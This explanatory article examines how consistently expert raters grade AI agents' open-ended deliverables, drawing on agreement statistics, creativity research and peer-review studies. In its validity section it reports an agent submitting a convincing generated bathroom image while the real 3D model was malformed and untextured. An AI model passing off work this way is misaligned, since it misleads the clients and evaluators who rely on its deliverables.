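# How reliably can experts grade the open-ended professional work of AI agents?

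## What does it mean for expert grading to be reliable?

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, using software tools as an office worker would, and hand in a finished product, or deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet, a technical drawing, a video or a change to a program. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A computer can do the scoring when a task has one right answer. An interior design or a market study has no answer key, so benchmarks of professional work often rely on expert raters, people with experience in the field who grade the deliverables. How much we can trust the scores depends on whether other raters, or the same raters grading again, would give similar grades. Most measures of this consistency come from medicine, education and psychology, where the problem arose long before AI agents existed.

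In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects completed by freelance professionals and gave the same briefs to AI agents. For one project, the client supplied a scanned plan of an apartment from the land register, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. Three raters independently compare the agent's files with the professional's. A rater gives a 1 if a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, a 2 if the client would accept it as equal to the professional's, and a 3 if it is better. The agent's work passes if at least two raters give it a 2 or a 3. The benchmark's public scoreboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, uses the correctness of an architectural plan as its example of a judgement that needs an expert.

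Suppose two raters give the agent's floor plan a 2, a third gives it a 1, and the plan passes. We could still doubt that result for several reasons, which it helps to consider separately.

Agreement is how closely different raters' grades match. Here one rater dissented, and three other experts might have voted the other way. Self-consistency is whether a single rater would grade the same work the same way twice, for example whether the dissenter would still give a 1 next month with no memory of the earlier grade. A study can measure the two separately. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, which tested a scale for judging the advice of hospital pharmacists in Germany, used one coefficient for agreement between raters and another for each rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings.

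A grade is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, in this case whether a client could use the work. For the apartment project, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update on the benchmark, shows the bathroom picture that GPT-5.5 submitted. The picture looks fine, but the agent made it with an image generator, and the actual 3D model is a malformed shape without textures. Three raters who looked only at the picture could all pass it, and all pass it again a month later, with perfect agreement and self-consistency even though their grades were wrong.

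*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) draws the same distinctions for an AI system that marks exams, and treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. The coefficients that follow all compare grades with other grades, so none of them would have revealed the fake bathroom.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same grade. With three raters, one can average this share over the three possible pairs. For the floor plan above, only one pair agrees, the two raters who gave it a 2, so raw agreement is one in three.

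Raw agreement can mislead because raters who guess also agree some of the time, and how often they agree depends on how often they choose each rating. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the example of raters judging whether caesarean sections were appropriate. If two raters each call 80% of the operations appropriate at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. In the real panel behind the example, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 60% to 82.5%. We can't tell whether those figures are good without knowing how often the raters said "appropriate".

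In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of cases on which two raters agree. Pe is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. It is calculated by multiplying, for each grade, the share of cases that received it from one rater by the share that received it from the other, then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) gives an example with 200 invented cases in three categories. The raters agree on 70% of the cases and would be expected to agree on 47.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475) = 0.429.

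This version treats every disagreement as equally bad, whereas weighted kappa gives partial credit for milder ones. In the same 200 cases, Fleiss and colleagues give two thirds of full credit when one rater chooses category 2 and the other category 3, four ninths for a mix of 1 and 3, and none for a mix of 1 and 2. The weighted agreement is then 0.787 against 0.567 by chance, and kappa rises to 0.508. It rises only because someone decided which disagreements matter more, and a reader of a weighted kappa needs to know that decision. On the Remote Labor Index the decision would be fairly easy, because a disagreement between 1 and 2 affects the pass rate and one between 2 and 3 does not.

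Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends this to a larger fixed number of ratings per deliverable. In Fleiss' kappa, observed agreement is the average share of rater pairs that agree, and chance agreement is calculated from how often all raters combined gave each grade.

Grading projects are often messier than that, because experts drop out or see different batches of work. Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps of this kind. It starts from disagreement:

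α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between the grades that a deliverable received. De is the disagreement expected if the same grades were assigned to the deliverables at random. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two grades, so that on an ordered scale a 1 and a 3 count as a larger disagreement than a 1 and a 2. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks for agents, uses the ordered version of alpha because its raters covered different subsets of the sample. It also computes alpha on the ratings from before the raters settled their differences, which matters because agreement after a discussion partly reflects the discussion itself.

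### When nearly everything fails

Chance correction has an odd consequence when one grade is very common, as has often been the case with agent work. Suppose raters A and B judge the same hundred deliverables, nearly all of them bad.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| **Total** | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Suppose two raters each grade the same 100 deliverables as pass or fail, and they agree on 94. If each rater fails 96% of the deliverables, they would be expected to agree on 92.3% by chance (0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.22. If the six disagreements stayed the same but the other 94 deliverables were split evenly into 47 shared passes and 47 shared failures, raw agreement would still be 94%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.88.

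The same thing happens with real ratings. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* uses a study in which two examiners rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those were a shared yes, and kappa was 0.18. When the article rebalanced the data to 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes, leaving the disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. In AI evaluation, the five annotators of *MARCH* (2025), a test of how language models handle ambiguous questions, had an average agreement of 0.978 both on whether answers were informative and on a check of the questions' ambiguity. Fleiss' kappa was 0.907 for informativeness but 0.589 for the ambiguity check.

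Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a fault. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that the overall frequencies of the grades are the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement. The objection is understandable, because an expert who rejects an empty file is not guessing, yet the formula treats a long run of such rejections as a sign that experts would often agree by chance. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, avoids the effect. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* finds that AC1 stays very close to raw agreement when all the agreement falls on a single grade.

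Raw agreement can be high even when one rater hasn't looked at the work. In the table above, a rater who failed all hundred deliverables without opening a file would agree with A 96 times, more often than the conscientious B does, but would have a kappa of 0. B does have trouble picking out the good work, having passed only one of the four deliverables that A passed. Raw agreement shows how often a second opinion would overturn a verdict. Kappa comes closer to measuring whether the raters can identify the same passes, but when passes are rare, there are few cases from which to judge that.

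The Remote Labor Index started out in this position. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on the pass-or-fail measure, when the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. If 94.4% is the share of rater pairs who gave the same verdict, kappa depends on how often individual raters gave a pass. They could have done so on somewhat more than 2.5% of projects, since a project fails by majority vote if only one rater passes it. The table gives kappa for several individual pass rates, assuming all raters gave passes equally often.

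| Share of passes among all ratings | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if raw agreement is 94.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 93.2% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 15.8% | 73.4% | 0.79 |
| 41.3% | 51.5% | 0.88 |

In the top two rows, a difference of one and a half percentage points in the raters' generosity more than doubles kappa. The lower rows use later pass rates, 15.8% for the model Fable 5 from the Center for AI Safety and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With passes that common, the paradox mostly disappears. But raw agreement may fall, as Mazeika and colleagues expected it to when the agents' work became more complex and its flaws harder to spot.

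### Severity and ranking

Kappa suits verdicts and short scales. For numerical grades, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the deliverables. The ICC has more than one form, and different forms can give quite different values for the same ratings.

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a simple model. Each rating is the sum of a general average, the true standing of the thing rated, the bias of the particular rater, and noise. For graded work, the bias is the rater's severity or leniency. Write D for the variance (the usual measure of spread) that comes from the deliverables, S for the variance that comes from severity, and E for the noise. Then:

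ICC for agreement = D / (D + S + E)

ICC for consistency = D / (D + E)

The agreement form, which Liljequist and colleagues write as ICC(A,1), counts differences in raters' severity as error, while the consistency form, ICC(C,1), does not. "Consistency" here refers to whether different raters put the deliverables in the same order with the same gaps between scores, not to whether one rater repeats an earlier grade.

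Suppose three raters grade five floor plans from 0 to 10:

| Floor plan | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

All three raters put the plans in the same order, with the same gaps between them. B scores each plan two points lower than A, and C scores each two points lower than B. The variance between plans is 5, the variance between the raters' averages is 4, and there is no noise. The consistency ICC is therefore 5/5 = 1, a perfect result, while the agreement ICC is 5/(5 + 4), or 0.56. Raw agreement is zero, since no two raters give a plan the same score. If the pass mark is 5, A passes four plans, B three and C one.

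Which of these figures matters depends on how the grades will be used. A harsh rater doesn't distort a comparison of which of two agents draws better plans if the same raters grade both, because the severity cancels out. If A grades one agent and C the other, the comparison can't separate the quality of the plans from the severity of the raters. A pass rate measures work against a fixed standard, so rater severity directly affects it. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency ICC and the agreement ICC whenever raters differ in severity, and treat a consistency ICC well above the agreement ICC as the sign that they do.

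AlGhamdi cites an example with all the pieces in it. In a 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 mark 31 English-language test essays that human examiners had also marked. The agreement ICC with the examiners was 0.61 and the consistency ICC was 0.77, because ChatGPT was the harsher marker. When it marked the essays afresh in new sessions, the ICC with its own earlier marks was 0.89. It repeated itself better than it matched the examiners in either sense. (With so few essays the estimates are loose: the 95% interval for the 0.61 runs from 0.02 to 0.85.)

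The ICC has its own version of the kappa paradox. Because D is the numerator, the ICC will be low if the deliverables hardly differ in quality, even when the raters are careful. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, had three neurosurgeons grade 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients ask after back surgery. For accuracy, 207 of the 270 grades were the maximum of 4, and the ICC for a single rater was 0.25. That low figure partly reflects real disagreement, but it may also reflect that the surgeons thought most of the answers were about equally good.

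### One rater or a panel

Every ICC so far describes the reliability of one rater's grades. Many studies average the grades of several raters and report the reliability of that average. This panel reliability is higher because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. Kara and Işık report both single-rater and panel reliability. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.524 for one neurosurgeon and 0.768 for the mean of three. For relevance, it was 0.154 for one and 0.353 for the mean of three.

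The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two figures. If r is the reliability of one rater and R that of the average of n raters, then

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging over n raters leaves the differences between deliverables unchanged and divides the error variance by n, so D / (D + E) becomes D / (D + E/n). Rewriting that in terms of r gives the formula. With r = 0.524 and n = 3, it yields 0.768, as Kara and Işık report.

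The formula can also be used to calculate a single judge's reliability from a panel's. Suppose a panel of ten judges has a reliability of 0.90. Then 0.90 = 10r / (1 + 9r), which gives r = 0.90 / 1.9, or about 0.47. If one of those judges graded alone, less than half of the variation in the grades would reflect differences in the work. If a panel of two judges reached 0.90, each judge would have a reliability of about 0.82. The two panels are equally reliable, so a reader who sees only the 0.90 cannot tell how reliable the individual judges were.

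The formula predicts measured reliability well. In *Better Together*, raters scored intelligence reports against the US government's standards for analysis, and the researchers computed the ICC of the average score for groups of different sizes. The formula predicts an ICC of 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen, based on the ICC of 0.498 for two. The measured values were 0.608 and 0.897.

The formula assumes that raters err independently. Raters who learned the job from the same instructions, or who have similar tastes, may err in the same direction, and averaging does not remove an error that everyone makes. For example, raters who never open the 3D file will all pass the fake bathroom, however many of them there are. The formula is also meant for averages of numerical grades, so it does not directly apply to a majority vote like the one the Remote Labor Index uses.

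A panel's averaged ratings can also be highly reliable when some pairs of raters are almost uncorrelated. *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* reports an ICC of 0.470 for a single rater's ratings of the dogs' motivation and 0.930 for the averaged ratings, which is what the formula gives for a panel of fifteen. Correlations between pairs of raters on that trait ranged from 0.044 to 0.844.

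## How consistently do experts judge creative work?

Creativity researchers faced the problem of grading open-ended work decades before anyone was grading AI agents. A poem has no answer key, and psychologists have never agreed on a definition of creativity precise enough to score against. To get around this, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique in 1982. Several people who know the field rate each work independently, without a rubric (a written list of criteria), and the researcher averages their ratings. Hundreds of studies have since used the technique, providing a long record of how much experts agree about open-ended work.

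### The procedure

Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, distinguish two definitions of creativity. Under the theoretical definition, a work is creative if it is both new and a useful, correct or otherwise valuable answer to an open-ended task. Under the definition used for measurement, a work is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree it is. With the second definition, researchers don't have to specify what counts as new or valuable, which may be impossible.

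Amabile wanted to know how people's surroundings affect their creativity, for example whether the promise of a reward reduces it. She therefore needed tasks where special skill made little difference. In one, participants get cardboard, glue and coloured paper, and have about fifteen minutes to make a collage that expresses silliness.

The researcher then recruits raters with roughly equal experience in the field, who need not be eminent. Hennessey and colleagues report that adults and children of many backgrounds rate collages reliably, though these researchers would choose from a much narrower group for physics or computer programs. The raters get no training or criteria, and they do not discuss the works. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, quote the instructions from an earlier experiment with stories,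 in which raters were told that what creativity meant to them "can remain a mystery" and that they did not need to define it or defend their choices.

Each rater sees the works in a different random order. If everyone used the same order, they might all tire at the same point and agree for reasons unrelated to the works. Raters compare the works with each other and not with an absolute standard, because nearly every participant's poem would get the lowest mark if compared with the best poetry ever written. When a task is new, raters also grade technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check whether "creative" means anything more to them than "well made" or "I like it".

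Last comes the reliability check. Most researchers use Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from educational testing that treats the raters like the questions in an exam:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the raters' variances / variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of raters, and a work's total score is the sum of its ratings. If the raters favour the same works, the variance of the total scores is much larger than the sum of the raters' separate variances, and alpha approaches 1. Hennessey and colleagues treat an alpha of 0.70 as acceptable in most cases. Once a panel reaches that level, the researcher uses each work's average rating as its score.

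Alpha is a measure of panel reliability, and it ignores severity. The three raters in the earlier floor plan example, who always scored two points apart, would have an alpha of exactly 1. Turning the Spearman–Brown formula around gives an estimate for one rater:

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

### Stories, poems, collages and designs

Amabile's participants all received the same task, whereas agent benchmarks include many different ones. Baer and colleagues tested whether the technique still works when assignments differ. They used writing by American 8th-graders from a national study of about 125 classrooms. Pupils had chosen samples of their best work, and in some classes the samples came from as many as 30 different assignments. Thirteen raters read 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems. Five were writers or editors, four teachers and four psychologists who study creativity. Working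 by post, they sorted each genre into piles of low, medium and high creativity, then subdivided the piles to make six levels.

Alpha was 0.940 for the stories, 0.957 for the narratives and 0.868 for the poems, higher than in almost all earlier studies. Baer and colleagues think the main reason is the unusually wide range of ability in the sample, which is plausible because alpha, like the ICC, rises when the works differ more in quality. Raters also compared works only with others of the same type, so they never had to decide whether a poem was more creative than a narrative.

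For one rater, the formula gives a reliability of 0.55 for stories, 0.63 for narratives and only 0.34 for poems. Baer and colleagues also drew three random pairs of raters for each genre and correlated their ratings. The average correlations were 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66, noticeably higher than the formula's figures, although the two methods should give similar results. The formula's figures are the better guide because they come from alphas that use all the ratings, while the correlations use only three of the 78 possible pairs of the thirteen raters for each genre.

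A second study found almost the same reliability for poems. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked ten published poets to rate 205 very short science-fiction poems that college students had written in ten minutes. The panel's reliability (alpha) was 0.832, which is equivalent to 0.33 for a single poet. Kaufman and colleagues also describe an early study by Amabile in which 14 students with no art training rated 20 collages with a panel reliability of 0.93.

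There is less evidence for design. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, searched nineteen design journals and found two studies that used the technique. Reliabilities ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 in one and from 0.81 to 0.86 in the other. One panel had ten industrial design graduate students, and the other had three design academics. The table matches panels to reliabilities by assuming that Jeffries lists both in the same order.

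| Works | Raters | Panel reliability | One rater (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 personal narratives | 13 writers, teachers and psychologists | 0.957 | 0.63 |
| 103 stories | the same 13 | 0.940 | 0.55 |
| 102 poems | the same 13 | 0.868 | 0.34 |
| 205 science-fiction poems | 10 poets | 0.832 | 0.33 |
| 20 collages | 14 students without art training | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Designs, first study | 10 graduate students | 0.66–0.81 | 0.16–0.30 |
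| Designs, second study | 3 academics | 0.81–0.86 | 0.59–0.67 |

The two design panels look fairly similar in the third column. In the last column, one academic is about as reliable as three to five students combined in the students' best case, and as seven to eleven in their worst.

These results are fairly typical. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, cite 21 studies by Amabile with reliabilities from 0.72 to 0.93. Her panels had 2 to 40 raters, with an average of just over ten. For a panel of ten, those reliabilities correspond to 0.20 to 0.57 for a single rater.

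Hickey (2001), in *An Application of Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, had five groups rate 11 pieces of music by fourth- and fifth-graders. Reliability was 0.73 among music theorists, 0.64 among music teachers, 0.61 among seventh-graders, 0.50 among second-graders and 0.04 among composers. These figures are for each group's combined ratings. A single theorist's reliability would be at most about 0.57 and a single teacher's 0.47, even if each group had only two members, and lower if the groups were larger. Eleven pieces are too few for precise estimates, but the composers agreed with each other far less than the second-graders did, and their ratings correlated very weakly or negatively with those of the other groups.

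### Criticisms and replies

Cseh and Jeffries (2019) show how much researchers' practice varies in *A Scattered CAT*, a critical review of the consensual assessment technique. One study used two raters to judge 439 engineering students' designs, and another used 134 members of the public to judge two mobile phone products. Rating scales run from three points to ten, often without explanation. In one data set each rater appears to have made 3,564 ratings, and it is hard to see how anyone could compare that many responses with one another. Some researchers let raters practise and discuss beforehand, which the technique forbids. Others tell raters to ignore technical quality, as Jeffries, Zamenopoulos and Green (2017) did with graphic design. A high alpha may therefore reflect shared expertise in one study and shared training in another.

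A large panel can reach the usual reliability threshold of 0.70 even when each rater is unreliable. Two raters reach it only if each has a reliability of 0.54, while ten need 0.19 each, and forty, the size of Amabile's largest panel, need just 0.06. Kaufman and colleagues had 106 college students rate the same science-fiction poems as the poets. The students' alpha was 0.935, higher than the poets' 0.832, but it fell to 0.575 when scaled down to a panel of ten and works out to about 0.12 for one student.

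Cseh and Jeffries compare the effect to a false positive and suggest that the risk rises with more than ten raters. That seems slightly off, because the average of the 106 students' ratings is dependable, in that another 106 similar students would put the poems in nearly the same order. The mistake is to conclude from the alpha of 0.935 that the students agree with each other or that they are right. Their averages barely matched the poets'. A study with a panel of any size can avoid wrongly inferring agreement by reporting single-rater reliability next to alpha.

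The most serious objection is that raters who agree with one another may still be measuring something other than creativity. Haiying Long, who reviewed 84 studies with Jue Wang, raises it in the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid* (2022). The studies rarely show whether raters gave a high score because a work was creative or because they liked it. Long disagrees with Hennessey and colleagues, who hold that reliability in this technique is equivalent to validity by definition, so researchers have to accept that a work is highly creative if suitable raters independently agree that it is.

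Hickey's composers show why the definition is awkward. A researcher who drops the composers and keeps the theorists because the theorists agree has selected for agreement without showing that the theorists are better judges of creativity. Hennessey herself found another awkward case when she asked undergraduates to rate collages by children and adults. One group received the artists' true ages, a second received the ages reversed, and a third received none. Both groups given ages scored the children's collages higher than the group given none. Reliability was high in all three groups, so a researcher could not have learned from any one group's alpha that the age labels affected the scores.

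Defenders of the technique reply that no better standard exists. Baer and McKool compare it to the Nobel Prizes, whose committees rely on expert opinion rather than checklists. They argue that a test or rubric could at best approximate the experts' opinion, so it makes little sense to check the experts' judgments against one. They accept that expert taste changes over time, but think this matters little for student poems, which are rarely cutting-edge.

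The argument from prizes settles whose opinion should count, but defenders have better evidence that panels rate creativity and not polish. In Amabile's collage studies, creativity ratings correlated at only 0.13 with technical goodness and −0.26 with neatness, but at 0.81 with novel use of materials. Baer also found that exercises aimed at poetry led students to write more creative poems but not more creative stories. Ratings that change only where training should change them are measuring something real. How well raters generally separate creativity from quality is less certain. Across their 84 studies, Long and Wang found strong evidence that creativity ratings track novelty, but weak evidence that they are distinct from technical goodness and liking.

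Both sides accept that a work's score depends on the set it is judged in. Raters compare works within a set, so a fairly good poem will score high among dull ones and lower among excellent ones. Baer and McKool suggest including in each set a few works whose standing is already known, as exam boards do to keep different versions of a test equally hard. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, think such shared items allow limited comparisons between sets but not full standardisation.

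### Modelling the raters

Alpha and simple averages treat differences between raters as noise. In 2019, Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed an alternative called judge response theory ("judge" is the usual word for a rater in creativity research). It adapts item response theory, a set of models from exam design that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. In judge response theory, the works replace the candidates and the raters replace the questions. *Item Response Theory for Creativity Measurement* (Myszkowski, 2024) gives creativity researchers a longer introduction to item response theory.

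In one common version, the probability that a rater gives a work at least a certain grade, say a 4 out of 6, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The quality of the work, θ, is measured in standard deviations from the average. The threshold, b, is the quality at which the rater is equally likely to give the grade or withhold it, so a harsh rater has a high b. The rater's discernment, a, determines how sharply the probability of giving the grade rises with quality. On a scale with several grades, each rater has a separate threshold for each step.

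Consider three invented raters.

| Rater | a | b | Chance of a 4 or more for an average poem | Chance for a poem one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 12% | 50% |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 62% |

B is harsh but just as discerning as A. C gives as many good grades as A on average poems, but C's grades hardly depend on the poem. Alpha would give a single number for all three. With the model, a researcher can correct for B's harshness and look for a replacement for C. If we consider only whether a poem gets a 4, the model gives A's verdict four times the weight of C's when estimating the poem's quality, whereas a plain average weights them equally.

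Alpha also gives one reliability for the whole set, although a panel may judge some levels of quality much better than others. In this model, a rater's verdict adds a²P(1 − P) of information, which is greatest when the rater is equally likely to give either verdict. Together, the verdicts of A, B and C add 1.48 for an average poem and 0.13 for a poem two standard deviations below average. The standard error, one divided by the square root of the information, therefore rises from about 0.8 to 2.8. All three raters are fairly sure to withhold a 4 from a weak poem, so their verdicts barely distinguish a weak poem from a dreadful one. The same would apply to raters who decide only whether a client would accept an agent's work, when nearly all of it is far below that standard.

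Judge response theory describes disagreement in more detail than alpha, but estimating a threshold and a discernment for each rater takes many ratings, far more than the 11 per person in Hickey's study. The model also assumes that all the raters are responding to one underlying quality and, like alpha, takes their consensus as the standard. If a researcher pooled Hickey's composers with the other adults, the model would probably classify the composers as undiscerning, when they may have been listening for something else.

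### How agent grading differs

The Remote Labor Index meets several of Amabile's conditions. Its briefs are open-ended, and three raters independently give an overall judgement. Its main result is also an average over many works, like Amabile's comparisons between groups of participants, so some of the error in individual grades cancels out.

Baer and colleagues' raters had 103 stories to sort into piles, but a rater of the apartment project sees only one deliverable from the agent and one from the professional, and applies an absolute standard, which Amabile's raters avoid. Baer and colleagues' thirteen raters also each read every piece of writing. No one is qualified to grade architecture, animation and music alike, so a benchmark that covers all three needs different raters for each. If the architects grade more harshly than the musicians, architecture will look harder for agents than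 it is.

Panels are smaller too. If floor-plan experts were individually as reliable as the ten poets, the average of three experts' ratings would have a reliability of 0.60, compared with 0.83 for the ten poets. The comparison may not hold, because creativity researchers try to keep technical quality out of the ratings, while a client who orders a floor plan cares most about whether the dimensions are right. Experts may agree more about a wrong dimension than about a poem, since they can check it against the original plan, but they will agree less if only some of them check.

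A benchmark could recover part of what is missing by collecting many agents' deliverables for the same brief and having the same raters grade them all in random order. It could also mix in a few human works that earlier panels had placed just above and just below what a client would accept.

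## How consistently do professionals judge each other's work?

A publication, research grant or promotion can depend on how a few qualified people judge someone's work, whereas nothing depended on the grades in most creativity studies. Researchers have often checked whether other qualified people would have agreed with these judgments. People who make them resemble graders of AI agents more closely than poets rating student poems do, because they judge professional work and often have to decide whether it is good enough.

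### Two committees for one paper

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where volunteer reviewers score each submission and a committee accepts or rejects it. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference, have twice sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment from 2021, in which the committees did not know the papers had been duplicated. Each committee had an area chair, who recommended a decision, and normally at least three reviewers.

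| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Kappa (calculated from the rows above) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.575 |

The 580 papers in the last column include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those 118 papers, kappa for 2021 would be 0.31.

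In 2021, two NeurIPS committees disagreed on only 23% of the papers they both reviewed, but most of their agreement was on rejections, because NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of its submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. If the committees had picked papers at random at the same rate, the figure would have been 77%. Rerunning the whole process would therefore replace about half of the accepted papers.

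Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the rate of splits to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed the chairs of split papers the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the replies the chair called the paper borderline, in 45% stood by the original verdict, and in 7% preferred the other committee's. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

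These results are for whole committees. To study individual reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of about 6,000 scores into the three parts used in the ICC: 1.28 for differences between papers, 0.24 for reviewers' severity and 1.27 for opinions that other reviewers did not share. That gives a consistency ICC of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50 for one reviewer. They treat this as a match for the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but each committee's score is an average of at least three reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of three reviewers with a reliability of 0.50 should correlate at 0.75. By the same formula, a committee correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of at most 0.29 for one reviewer, and the 2021 correlation implies at most 0.31.

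The lower figures are probably the better guide. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other in discussion, and the variance model would count the resulting agreement as real quality. In 2021, discussion raised the correlation between separate committees' average scores only from 0.575 to 0.586. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise at another machine-learning conference, ICLR, without using duplicate committees. Its simulated pairs of committees disagreed about as often as the real pairs did at NeurIPS in 2021.

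### Journals, grants, essays and employees

Journal reviewers are about as consistent. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 70 coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts, including some meeting abstracts. The average ICC for one reviewer was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17. The true ICC may be lower. Small studies reported higher figures than large ones, presumably because small studies with disappointing results are hard to publish. Giving large studies more weight lowers the average ICC to 0.23.

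The largest body of evidence on grant review comes from Norway. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four funders. Typically, three to five reviewers scored each application from 1 to 7. The reliability of a single reviewer's score ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, and the reliability of the average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65.

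Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had many judges grade the same student papers to learn why readers disagree about writing when students apply to college. More than half of the variability in the grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences, so the reliability of a single grade was below 0.5.

Supervisors rating the same employee agree somewhat more than reviewers do. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) found an average reliability of 0.52 for one supervisor's rating of an employee's overall performance. Colleagues' ratings of each other were less reliable. Supervisors may agree more than reviewers because they see months of someone's work, but also because they may have discussed the employee with each other.

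The book *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a similar check at an insurance company. Underwriters, who set the price of a policy, independently priced the same cases, and their quotes differed by far more than executives had expected. The company loses customers when quotes are too high and money when they are too low. The audit measured the gap between pairs of quotes, and that gap can't be converted into an ICC without knowing how much the cases differed in risk.

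### The same person on another day

Two reviewers can disagree because one is generally harsher, because they value different things in a particular application, or because one would have scored it differently on another day. Kahneman and colleagues call these level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise.

Differences in reviewers' general harshness explain surprisingly little of the variation in their scores. At NeurIPS in 2014, they accounted for about 9% of the total variance (0.24 of 2.79). When Hesselberg and colleagues rescaled each Norwegian reviewer's scores to remove harshness and leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%.

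Measuring occasion noise requires reviewers to grade the same work twice. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) found no earlier test of this in grant review. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to score summaries of invented applications from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), the scale used by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Two weeks later, 83 of them scored the same summaries again. The second time, they saw only the scale's verbal labels, which was meant to make it harder to repeat a number from memory.

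| Application described in the summary | Reviewers who scored it twice | ICC of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| No weaknesses | 83 | 0.61 |
| Risky method | 26 | 0.00 |
| Risky investigator | 27 | 0.53 |
| Both risks | 30 | 0.62 |

Schmaling and Gallo calculated each ICC across the reviewers of a single summary, so it measures the share of the variance in scores that came from lasting differences between reviewers, not how well reviewers tell good applications from bad ones. For the application without weaknesses, 61% of the variance came from differences between reviewers that persisted two weeks later, and the other 39% came from reviewers changing their scores. For the application with a risky method, reviewers who had been more generous than the others the first time were no more likely to be generous the second time.

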